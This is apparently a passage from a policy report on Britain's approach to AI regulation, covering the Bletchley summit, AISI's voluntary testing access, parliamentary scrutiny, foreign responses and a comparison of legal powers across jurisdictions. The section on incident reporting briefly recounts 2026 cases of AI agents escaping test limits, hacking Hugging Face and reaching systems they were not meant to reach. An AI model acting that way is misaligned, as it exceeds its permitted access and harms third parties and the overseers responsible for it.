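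The committee wanted a modest bill. At a minimum, it would have enacted the duty to have due regard that ministers were holding in reserve. That would have shown the public that ministers meant what they had written in March, but a duty on regulators would not have worried OpenAI or Meta. The MPs did, however, leave room for "whatever statutory measures as may be needed".

The King's Speech came five days after the Bletchley summit and contained no AI bill. Clark called this "disappointing" in comments The Independent published, and in a statement, *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023), the committee contrasted the summit's call for global action with the lack of AI legislation at home. The government's formal reply to the interim report appeared on 16 November, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, a list of the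 inquiry's publications. Ministers wrote that "rather than rushing to legislate" they wanted to learn about the models' abilities and risks while considering how to act.

At the December hearing, Clark asked Donelan how a one-clause bill requiring regulators to heed the government's own principles could stifle innovation. She answered that regulators had to obey existing legislation anyway, and that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect of AI alone. Clark pointed out that the government itself had proposed the duty in its white paper. Donelan replied, correctly, that the white paper had not promised it within that Parliament; ministers had written only "when parliamentary time allows". She did not explain how the duty would have hurt innovation, though her preference for one broader law later over a narrow one now was easier to defend.

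Committee members disagreed about this. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative member who co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI, told Donelan he was pleased that there was no bill, because people kept calling for legislation without saying what it should cover.

In February 2024, in a notice headed *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*, Clark welcomed the government's promise to look for gaps in regulators' powers, as his committee had recommended. The committee's final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), came out on 28 May, after Sunak had called the election and too late for the government to act on the analysis. The MPs no longer asked for an immediate bill, but wanted the next government to "stand ready" to legislate if regulators' existing powers and the companies' voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

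They also tried to make the threat of a law more definite. They asked the government to specify the criteria that would trigger legislation, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, and to report to Parliament every quarter on whether those criteria had been met. Quarterly reports would have given companies a regular date on which their refusals might count against them. Ministers could have promised the reports in February and still been free to wait.

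The committee called the £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient". If the 14 regulators that had to publish their plans for AI had split it equally, each would have received the equivalent of about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain. The comparison is a little unfair, since a regulator does not need to match the income of the companies it supervises. But the funding was still small, and Manancourt and colleagues reported that as many as 90 regulators might have to bid for it.

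### The promise that MPs could not check

The committee was more worried about refused access, because it bore directly on what the government had told the public. At the December hearing Donelan had said that the companies "voluntarily signed up to that landmark agreement" on testing models before release. On 17 April 2024 Clark asked her in the Commons whether AISI had received the developers' forthcoming models "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and whether companies had made changes when asked (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). According to the committee's final report, she did not confirm which models AISI would test.

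Politico published its story two days later. In their report the MPs wrote that, if it was true, the lack of access would undermine AISI's mission and its ability to increase public trust. They asked the government to publish:

- which models AISI had tested before release, how, and what it had found;
- whether developers had made changes as a result, or had declined to;
- which models AISI had failed to obtain, and the reasons;
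- the names of any developers that had refused access, with their justifications.

In its report, the committee referred cautiously to a "reported agreement" at Bletchley. But in its press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, Clark stated as fact that developers had agreed to submit new models to AISI. The published Bletchley statement contains no such commitment. The MPs had relied on ministers and officials, including Matt Clifford, Sunak's summit representative, who had said nine developers had agreed to pre-deployment testing "for the most extreme risks".

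The government damaged its credibility by exaggerating what had been agreed at Bletchley. Ministers had described it as an agreement, so well-informed MPs from the governing party concluded that companies might have broken their word and that the government would not say which ones. If ministers had described it as the start of a negotiation, a few refusals in the spring would have looked like ordinary difficulties. The committee's disappointment is better evidence of damaged credibility than complaints from people who had never believed in the policy, because these MPs admired AISI and praised how quickly it had recruited good staff.

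Sunak's ministers never had to answer the final report. Labour replied in January 2025, and SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records that it agreed AI-specific legislation was required and promised to consult shortly. The government was less forthcoming about the list of models and refusals. According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, it said many of the details were commercially sensitive. That may justify withholding test results, but it is a weak reason for not disclosing that a company refused testing.

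### Leadership abroad and law at home

The Ada Lovelace Institute had raised the problem of credibility before the summit. In its July 2023 briefing, the institute argued that international agreements were unlikely to make AI safer unless countries had strong domestic rules that could change companies' incentives, and that Britain's claim to lead therefore depended on "getting the domestic regime right". It also asked for compulsory reporting by developers of foundation models.

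The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument is about how agreements work, and it is not evidence that anyone had stopped believing the government. The Bletchley Declaration supports its main premise, since the governments there encouraged companies to be open but could not compel them. The argument underrates what a government can achieve by spending money and hiring experts, as AISI earned respect from people inside the companies without any legal powers. But the Ada Lovelace Institute was right that AISI could not gain the right to see a model this way if the developer refused. When the consultation response appeared in February 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director, Michael Birtwistle, warned that further delay could leave Britain "powerless" to prevent AI risks.

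Trade unions also doubted the promise, but because it did not seem to concern their members. Tests for biological weapons offer little reassurance to someone who fears that an algorithm will reject their job application. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress told ITPro after Sunak's speech that workers and employers urgently needed new employment law, without which the labour market risked becoming "a wild west". In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, Andrew Pakes of the Prospect union complained that the organisers had left workers and unions out of the summit.

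### The complaint that ministers worried too much

Other critics thought the government had talked too much about extreme dangers. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024), chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell, reported on large language models on 2 February, four days before the consultation response. It judged that ministers had become preoccupied with a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted them to do more to gain the technology's benefits and to address more immediate risks to security and society, and warned that Britain would otherwise fall behind and lose influence. Ritchie and colleagues recount that a Lords committee had already concluded in 2018 that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines.

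The government partly agreed with the peers that it was too preoccupied with safety. In a UK Parliament transcript, a government witness concedes that much of what officials had been saying was about safety, and wishes they could "talk with equal emphasis about safety and innovation". In her formal reply to the peers on 17 April, Donelan (2024) agreed that large language models would change the world about as much as the internet had. That same day she was questioned about access by Clark, the chairman of another committee, who doubted that her safety policy was working.

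The Lords committee objected to where the government put its attention, and the Commons committee to the lack of powers behind its promises. These criticisms are compatible, because a government can spend too much time talking about catastrophe and still lack the means to prevent one. Criticism from both sides was therefore not evidence that ministers had struck the right balance.

Employers were mostly glad that no law was coming. On the day of Sunak's speech, the CBI (2023), Britain's best-known business lobby, welcomed his refusal to rush to regulate. But it also wanted the government to carry out the white paper with "equal vigour" to the summit, citing its own estimate that AI adoption could add £38 billion to the economy by 2030. Most of its members were companies that would use AI, and they needed to know what the FCA or the ICO would expect of them. They doubted whether ministers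 would deliver the government's existing domestic policy.

Technology companies were similarly divided. Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK, which represents the open-source software industry, told ITPro that Sunak was right not to rush and hoped Britain would avoid Europe's mistakes, but said he would have to follow up with principles-based regulation to win people's trust. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a London company that builds image generators, told an event at the Royal Society that the emphasis on the frontier reduced the debate to "a small basket of speculative risks" and neglected everyday ones. He also wanted ministers to make competition a priority, which would have suited Stability, a much smaller company than its American rivals.

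ITPro contrasted Sunak's position with the demands of businesses, but the surveys it cited do not show much demand for a law. In one, 99% of European business and IT professionals worried about criminals and hostile states exploiting AI. Someone with that worry might still prefer better security software to new legislation.

### What the public said it wanted

In the winter of 2022–23, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 4,010 adults in Britain about 17 uses of AI, including facial recognition at borders and the assessment of loan applications. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% chose laws and regulations. The institutes repeated the survey in the autumn of 2024 with 3,513 people across the UK, and the figure rose to 72%. This time, 88% also thought it important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of an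 AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

The Ada Lovelace Institute cited the first survey in its 2023 briefing as evidence that the public wanted trustworthy systems and someone to hold accountable when things went wrong, which is a fair reading. Both surveys are weaker evidence of what people thought of Sunak's policy, because the institutes finished the first before Donelan published the white paper and began the second after Sunak had left office. Neither included a question about whether people believed the government's assurances or had heard of AISI.

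The survey questions also leave room for a defence of the white paper. The Equality Act and data protection law already apply to AI in lending, and people who wanted laws on it may not have known that. The questions also didn't ask people to weigh a law against slower innovation or fewer products, and support for most kinds of regulation falls when a survey mentions drawbacks. The ten-point rise could reflect two years of news about chatbots as easily as disappointment with ministers.

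The 88% figure is the most relevant to the government's position because it concerns a power that no British body had over a foundation model before deployment. Most people would probably endorse such a power over any dangerous product, so the figure is weak evidence of attitudes to AI in particular. It does mean that Sunak could not have cited public opinion to defend leaving AISI without powers. To find out whether people believed they were being kept safe, a pollster would have had to tell them that companies could refuse AISI's tests, then ask how much they trusted the system.

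## What kind of leadership Britain claimed and how other governments responded

In his London Tech Week speech of June 2023, Sunak also appealed to an audience abroad. He said that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety" and that his strategy was "to lead at home; to lead overseas", and to improve public services. By November, ministers were telling Parliament that Britain had established itself as the global leader. Whether they were right, and whether the claim needed a British law to support it, depends on what they meant by leading.

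### Convening, expertise and rules

A government can lead by convening other governments and companies to agree on a text, by having officials who understand the technology better than their counterparts abroad, or by making rules that other countries copy. Sunak and his ministers claimed to lead in all three ways, sometimes in one speech.

| Claim | Who made it | Kind of leadership |
|---|---|---|
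| Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety | Sunak, June 2023 | Convening |
| Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other government | Sunak, June 2023 | Expertise |
| Britain would be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation | Sunak, June 2023 | Convening or rules, depending on the reading |
| AISI would be a "global hub on AI safety" | Sunak, November 2023 | Expertise |
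| AISI would be an "international standard bearer" | Donelan, November 2023 | Expertise, and possibly rules |
| Britain was working on "the most advanced AI protections of any country in the world" | The press release launching AISI, November 2023 | Rules, since protection depends on someone having the power to act |

Britain's claim to lead on protections is the hardest to defend, because China already had binding rules on some AI systems, the EU was finishing its AI Act, and Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) could not make a company change anything.

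A government can host international talks on AI without having an AI law, and the lack of fixed rules may even make hosting easier, because guests don't have to worry about endorsing them. Forrester analyst Martha Bennett told the Irish technology news site Silicon Republic that the countries at Bletchley would never have agreed to the Declaration if it had contained meaningful detail on regulation. Irene Bertschek, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, thought the text was about as concrete as anyone could expect from so many signatories. Sunak probably got both the United States and China to agree to it because he asked neither to change its laws.

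Expertise needs money, good staff and access to models. According to Ritchie and colleagues, AISI's £100 million in funding was far more than the EU and the United States gave their equivalents. A law would have helped AISI when a company refused it access to a model, but AISI could hire people and write tests without legal powers.

The lack of legislation matters most to Britain's claim to lead by setting rules that other countries copy, although such rules need not come from a new Act. In 2015 the FCA opened a regulatory sandbox in which financial companies could test products under its supervision. Regulators around the world adopted the idea, and the EU included sandboxes in its draft AI Act. A government that relied on existing regulators could therefore still have hoped that other countries would adopt its methods, but Britain had no rule on frontier models for them to copy.

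### What the "geographical home" could have meant

The Independent's *Sunak to pitch UK as ‘geographical home’ of AI regulation* reported that the Prime Minister was presenting Britain as a potential home for a global regulator, based on extracts released before his June speech. The speech is consistent with that reading, because Sunak used the phrase "geographical home" just after announcing the summit, which he compared to COP, the United Nations climate conference.

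A country can host a global regulator without having much law of its own on the subject. Austria has hosted the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna since 1957, and has banned nuclear power stations since 1978. Sunak needed other governments to create a regulator, but those at the Bletchley summit did not. Bennett told Silicon Republic that the summit had "dashed" hopes of even a new global research body. COP was also an awkward comparison for someone who wanted a permanent home, since it meets in a different country almost every year, and the AI summits likewise moved on to Seoul and Paris.

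Sunak may have meant instead that Britain would write the rules that other countries adopted. That would have required Britain to have rules, but four months later he was defending his decision not to rush to regulate. With that phrase, he had therefore promised either an institution that Britain could not create alone or rules that it had chosen not to write yet.

### Whether other countries would copy Britain

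Before Sunak announced the summit, Huw Roberts and colleagues had considered whether the white paper's approach could achieve its aim to "lead the international conversation on AI governance". In their May 2023 paper, *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, they inferred that ministers wanted leadership to bring a reputation that would attract AI companies and a world more in line with British values.

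They saw openings for Britain. Besides sandboxes, it was ahead in planning for AI assurance, which means audits, impact assessments and other checks that a system is lawful and works as its makers claim. The EU's draft law required some of these checks, but the EU had given less thought to who would carry them out. British officials and companies could have shaped the international technical standards for such audits, which other countries might then have adopted.

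But Roberts and colleagues feared that Britain would become "a reluctant follower" if it did not change course. Their main reason was the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Companies that sell in many countries often find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to build different versions of a product. To avoid a second set of rules, they then press other governments to match the first. The EU's data protection law spread partly in this way. If the EU and the United States coordinated their AI rules, Britain's lighter ones would become "effectively obsolete" for several types of AI, because companies would already be meeting stricter ones.

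The EU also had more direct influence over Britain. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to Britain only while the European Commission judges British data protection adequate, and the Commission's 2021 judgement was set to expire after four years. Northern Ireland follows some EU product rules under the Brexit settlement, so parts of the AI Act might apply there but not in the rest of the UK.

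Roberts and colleagues wanted the government to put the white paper's principles on a statutory footing immediately, which they thought would strengthen regulators and help them cooperate. By their own reasoning, though, this probably would not have been enough to make Britain a leader in rule-making, because the Brussels Effect depends on the size of the EU's market as well as on its laws. They also thought the British market alone was too small to sustain an AI auditing industry. An Act was probably necessary for other countries to copy binding British rules, but many national laws are never copied elsewhere. The Brussels Effect is also weak for low-risk systems, where Britain kept more freedom.

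The analysis predates the summit and AISI, so it is a good guide to Britain's prospects in rule-making but of little use for judging its convening and expertise, where Britain later did better.

### What foreign officials said about British law

No foreign government appears to have criticised Britain in public for having no AI law. The nearest thing is a remark by unnamed aides to Kamala Harris, the American vice-president. They told Politico on 1 November 2023 that she intended to present America's way of handling AI as the blueprint for every country, including Britain (article reprinted in Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK*, 2024). They did not identify any fault in Britain's approach. Politico's reporters, not the aides, wrote that Britain was "falling behind" the EU, Canada and the United States on concrete rules.

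Later events have only partly supported that judgement. Canada's AI bill never became law, and President Trump revoked the American executive order in January 2025. Of the three, only the EU put lasting general rules on AI into force.

Some European politicians criticised voluntary schemes in general. In Axios' *An EU lawmaker reflects on a trip to Washington* (2023), a member of the European Parliament recalled trusting a code of conduct to deal with misinformation on social media, and concluded years later that "solely with voluntary compliance you're not achieving anything". The lawmaker was explaining Europe's mistake to Americans, but a British minister could also have learned from it.

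Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in her speech at Bletchley, published as *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), that complex algorithms "can never be exhaustively tested" and that developers therefore had to act swiftly when problems appeared. She said public authorities needed binding rules and powers of intervention "as a complement and backstop to self regulation". Britain had no such backstop for frontier models, and listeners who knew the white paper could have taken her speech as an argument against Sunak's decision to put off legislation.

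But von der Leyen had another reason to make the argument, since she was promoting the AI Act, which was in its last months of negotiation. She did not mention British law. She addressed Sunak and Harris by their first names and offered cooperation between a future European AI Office and the new British and American institutes.

Not all EU members shared von der Leyen's confidence in binding rules. Later that month France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models. It reportedly proposed "mandatory self-regulation", while Spain and others wanted stricter rules, according to *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. Three of the EU's largest governments were thus arguing for a position on frontier models closer to Sunak's than to hers.

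A briefing from the European Parliament's research service (2024) described Britain's "light regulatory approach" in the passage before its account of the summit. This shows that European officials knew of both policies, but not that they thought one discredited the other.

The lack of public criticism is weak evidence in either direction. Guests rarely attack their host's domestic policy, and most of the governments at Bletchley had no AI law of their own, nor had the American Congress passed one. Harris told her London audience that many existing laws already applied to AI companies, which was also the British government's argument. According to Cooley, Sunak had acknowledged at the summit that binding requirements would "likely be necessary", so a visitor who favoured legislation could have thought Britain was just slower to legislate. We cannot conclude from this record that foreign governments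 thought Britain's position lacked credibility, but their behaviour does show where they were prepared to follow Britain.

### The American announcements

On 26 October, the day of Sunak's Royal Society speech, Harris's press secretary said in *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (2023) that the vice-president's trip to Britain would advance the administration's "global leadership" on AI. Four days later, Biden signed an executive order that set reporting duties for AI developers. On 1 November, as the summit opened, Harris spoke at the American embassy in London, about 50 miles from the venue, and the United States announced its own AI safety institute.

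To some observers, the American order looked like a deliberate attempt to take over the summit. Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, a British foreign affairs institute, noted in the BBC's *US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety* that the order mentioned the summit under the heading of advancing American leadership abroad. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) that the United States "definitely cut across the summit" and that the timing was insensitive. At Bletchley, Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, said that countries had to find global solutions together but that "we will compete as nations".

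The two governments gave a friendlier account. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had informed London of its planned institute months earlier, and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. The US Department of Commerce (2023) said in its press release that the new institute would work with Britain's. Sunak told Politico he was "really pleased" that the Americans had chosen that moment.

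Officials had good reason to deny a quarrel, but the details support them on one point. If London had known about the American institute for months, the institute was not a hasty reply to Sunak's announcement of 26 October. Nor did Biden's staff write the order because of the summit. White House officials said that by June Harris was already asking for a timetable and pressing colleagues to finish it quickly. The summit probably did affect the date, since those officials also said she wanted to bring a finished order. The order came four days after a meeting of the Council of Europe committee negotiating an AI treaty, as Verfassungsblog's *Biden, Bletchley, and the emerging international law of AI* (2023) points out, so Washington had more than one negotiation to influence that autumn.

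*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is the best evidence that the American government considered voluntary measures insufficient. Harris called the promises that AI companies had made to the White House "an initial step". She said that without regulation and strong government oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, their communities and democracy, and she wanted legislation soon. Sunak accepted that companies should not be left to judge themselves, but he was content with voluntary testing for the time being.

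Kamala Harris's remarks were about American companies and politics, and she did not contrast them with British policy. She disagreed more plainly with Sunak about which dangers mattered. She accepted that AI-designed weapons could threaten humanity, but asked of an elderly man who lost his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, "Is that not existential for him?" She also described a father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, replied that people made too much of the difference between short-term and long-term risks, since companies were already training much more powerful models.

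The next day, Harris told journalists at Bletchley that Sunak had "shown great leadership in bringing us all together", according to *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters* (2023). She then called American action "a model of the work that each government can do". She praised Britain for convening the summit but claimed leadership in government action for the United States. Sunak did not contest this. When the two met in Downing Street, he called her "a leader on this important topic", according to *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting* (2023).

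The relatively small size of Britain's AI industry probably explains more of this response than its lack of legislation does. British AI companies attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a tenth of the American total, according to Stanford figures cited by Bloomberg. Most of the companies that AISI wanted to test were American. Sunak had sought Biden's backing in June before announcing the summit, but Biden did not attend. A British Act on frontier models would have made Harris's contrast between voluntary and binding measures less awkward for her hosts, but the United States would still have expected to lead.

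### The G7 and China

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October, the day Biden signed his order. In ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, Bennett included the G7 texts among the initiatives with more substance than the Bletchley Declaration. The texts may well have drawn attention away from the summit, but they don't show how other governments judged Britain, because Britain is a G7 member and agreed to them. The G7 had also begun the work at Hiroshima in May 2023, before Sunak announced the summit.

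China's signature was Sunak's most unusual success. Members of his own party had opposed inviting China, and according to Ritchie and colleagues his officials did not know whether it would accept. He told Politico that it had been a long time since the Americans, the Europeans, the Chinese and the British had "all signed the same bit of paper". *AI regulation*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank Friends of Europe, also described the presence of Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, as the most unusual thing about the summit.

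In remarks quoted by ITPro, Wu asked for developing countries to have a greater say in governing AI and for companies to release AI under open-source terms. China was also facing American controls on the advanced chips it needed to train models, so it had an obvious interest in a meeting that treated it as an equal. These aims did not depend on what Britain's Parliament had passed. China's signature shows that Britain could convene rivals, but it is not evidence of whether Beijing respected Britain's domestic rules.

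The arrangement was also fragile. China took no part in the testing session on the second day at Bletchley and did not sign the declaration at Seoul six months later. China signed again in Paris in February 2025, but Britain, by then under a Labour government, declined to sign.

### What other governments took from Britain

The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* is the harshest foreign commentary on Sunak's claim. That month, the Australian think tank described a country of "repeated ambitious-sounding declarations, undermined by limited delivery on AI governance". It argued that Britain did not want to follow the EU and could not shape its rules, while Washington did not see Britain as a relevant partner and Singapore paid it little attention. Only Australia still showed some deference, describing British AI policy in detail in an official paper on responsible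 AI. The institute dismissed the Declaration as platitudes that added nothing to the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics that 193 countries adopted in 2021.

It was too pessimistic about Britain's chances of finding partners. On the day AISI opened, the UK government announced that Singapore had agreed to work with the institute on testing. In the same announcement, Japan said it appreciated Britain's leadership in holding the summit, and Germany said it was "interestedly taking notice" of AISI and looked forward to exploring ways to cooperate. These statements are weak evidence of support because Britain collected them for its own press release, but Singapore's agreement committed a named public body to the work.

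The United States did more. In April 2024 Donelan travelled to Washington to sign the agreement under which the two institutes would test models together. Raimondo, in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, called it the "culmination" of a commitment she had made at Bletchley. The Lowy Institute had thought the agreement could have more substance than the Declaration, and said the real test would be to put it into practice quickly and get genuine cooperation from companies. Joint tests of two companies' models followed that autumn. The partnership also helped Britain because the American institute had a better claim on American companies than AISI did.

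Other countries then founded AI safety institutes, Japan in February 2024 and Canada and South Korea in November. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had called at Bletchley for every country to have such an institute and for all of them to work as a network. The governments that signed the Seoul declaration supported expanding such a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

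It is uncertain how much Britain caused other governments to set up AI safety institutes. The United States was planning its institute before Sunak named Britain's, although Britain already had a taskforce at work by then. Governments that founded institutes later could look to both examples. Still, Britain had the first team of its kind inside a G7 government, and it is reasonable to credit the summit with creating the expectation that a government serious about AI would have an institute.

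Most of these institutes, like AISI, have no power to compel companies. The European AI Office, which also belongs to the network, is an exception because it enforces the AI Act. Governments therefore copied the part of Sunak's policy that needed no law, but there is much less evidence that they copied his framework for regulators. South Korea, Britain's partner at the Seoul summit, passed a general AI law in December 2024.

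The Seoul commitments are the best evidence that Britain also helped to set rules. Most of the sixteen companies that promised to publish safety frameworks had none until then, and some, including a Chinese company, would have been hard to reach through British law. But according to Ritchie and colleagues, the commitments Britain and South Korea secured drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Britain's contribution was to bring companies together and persuade more of them to commit to the practice.

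Informed outsiders mostly gave Britain credit on those terms. GZERO Media's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder*, an American commentary, called the Declaration a statement of intent with no means of enforcement, but reported that experts praised Sunak's success with China. In 2024 Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* that Sunak had given Britain a "niche" in global AI governance. He expected Starmer to keep it, "dialed down a peg or two".

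## What legal powers could have changed

People who wanted Sunak to pass a frontier AI law did not all want the same one. Some would have settled for a duty on companies to tell AISI about a new model, while others wanted ministers to be able to keep a dangerous model off the market. Parliament could create any of these five powers without the others:

- Notification: a company must tell officials that it is training or about to release a model above some threshold.
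- Access: a company must let officials test the model.
- Safety evidence: a company must show how it has tested the model and reduced the risks.
- Incident reports: a company must tell officials when a model has caused harm or escaped its controls.
- Stopping a release: officials can delay a model, or order a company to withdraw one.

### What consent provided and what needed a law

Without a duty to notify, AISI learned about a new model when its developer chose to mention it. Under a notification law, AISI would have learned little more about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which cooperated from late 2024, but more about Meta, xAI and Mistral, which have no named model in its published list of work. Ministers would also have had a full list of the models above the threshold. MPs could have compared it with the models AISI had tested to see which companies were not taking part in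 testing, which Greg Clark's committee tried and failed to find out in 2024.

Voluntary cooperation has worked best for access to models. A law could give AISI the right to test an unwilling company's model, a minimum number of days to do so and a say in which version it received, but it could not make the company helpful.

Clark's committee wanted Sunak to include a bill in the King's Speech of November 2023, though a more modest one than an access bill. If he had included an access bill, it would have become law in late 2024, on Donelan's estimate that legislation takes about a year, provided it survived the election. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had begun giving AISI models before release. The law would have come too late for the disputes of spring 2024 and would mainly have affected companies that were still not cooperating. A bill introduced alongside the white paper in March 2023 might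 have been in force in time.

Under a duty to supply safety evidence, the company would test the model and have to stand behind the results, whereas with access AISI does the testing. Companies already publish safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments, but on their own terms and timetable. A law could set a deadline and penalise false statements. It would not need a scientific definition of "safe", because officials could ask each company to explain its own tests and limits. But a company can write a reassuring document about a model it has tested badly, so this evidence would be much more useful to a government that can also test the model.

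The case for compulsory incident reporting grew much stronger in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to ministers to ask what companies had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

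Three days later Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament about the summer's incidents in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026, HCWS314). He described cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had reported. Agents had reached real systems they were not meant to reach, and in one case hundreds of them had coordinated over several days. Narayan mentioned no legal duty to report these incidents. A law could set a deadline for reporting and punish concealment, which would matter most for incidents a company would prefer to keep quiet.

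Narayan also wrote, as reassurance, that existing good practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. That also means that some of the world's richest technology companies, and AISI, had not followed good practice, which is a reason to doubt that more advice will be enough.

Only a law can let officials stop a release against a company's wishes, because the Seoul commitments leave that decision to each company. Officials can also misuse this power more easily than any other while tests cannot show that a model is safe. The power matters most when a company plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then copy and run the model. If a model is available only through the company's own service, officials can still have it switched off after release.

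### What other governments wrote into law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied mainly on companies notifying the government. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report how they protected these models from theft and what their own red-team tests had found. The order did not give officials the power to test or stop a model.

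The US Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The duty had lasted less than fifteen months. A president can impose or remove such a duty in a day, whereas a British government would have to ask Parliament to repeal an Act.

The EU's AI Act goes much further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of Biden's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing them. This partly addresses Sunak's problem, because the law can still work if the threshold becomes outdated.

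Developers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

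The EU therefore has all five powers in some form, but they apply only if a company places its model on the European market. Developers do not need a European official's approval before releasing a model, and the Commission has no routine period for testing it beforehand. Three companies have voluntarily given AISI more access for testing before release than the law gives the Commission.

California and New York chose to require disclosure from AI developers rather than inspect them. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and puts its heaviest duties on developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report on its risks. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.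 The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature originally passed a ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor, so neither state can stop a release under these laws.

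| Power | British voluntary system | American order, October 2023 to January 2025 | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | If the company chooses | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Yes, above 10²⁵ operations | No duty to notify the state before training |
| Access | By consent, common at three companies from late 2024 | No | Yes, once the model is on the market | No |
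| Safety evidence | Frameworks and reports, on the company's timetable | Results of the company's own tests | Yes | Published frameworks and reports |
| Incident reports | If the company chooses | No | Yes | Yes, within 15 days or 72 hours |
| Stopping a release | Only the company decides | No | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | No |

A British law like California's would have been fairly easy to write, since the duties in California's law largely repeat what companies promised at Seoul. The public would have gained more from it than AISI would, because AISI already knew more about some models than the companies published.

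### The interruption of September 2026

In the autumn of 2026 AISI lost access to a model for a reason unrelated to its dealings with the developer. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies".

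Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1 from AISI. It was offering the model only to a group of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), interpreted the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. The interruption may have lasted longer than 17 days, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story. The reversal did not require Anthropic to hand over the model.

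Sunak argued for voluntary access on the grounds that companies would cooperate with an institute they trusted. Anthropic evidently did trust AISI, which had tested its Mythos Preview in the spring. In June the American government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreigners, yet a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*. By September that trust was not enough to prevent an interruption. Anthropic's consent turned out to depend on a government that was not a party to the arrangement, and Britain had no legal claim to set against that government's request. The testing agreement that Donelan had signed in Washington in 2024 did not prevent the interruption either.

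A British law requiring every company to give AISI its frontier models two weeks before release would probably not have got AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had built the model in the United States, kept it there and offered it only to American organisations, so a British court would have struggled to find any conduct in Britain for the law to apply to. If the law had claimed to cover the model anyway, Anthropic would have had to choose between incurring a British penalty and displeasing the US government, which had blocked its releases three months earlier.

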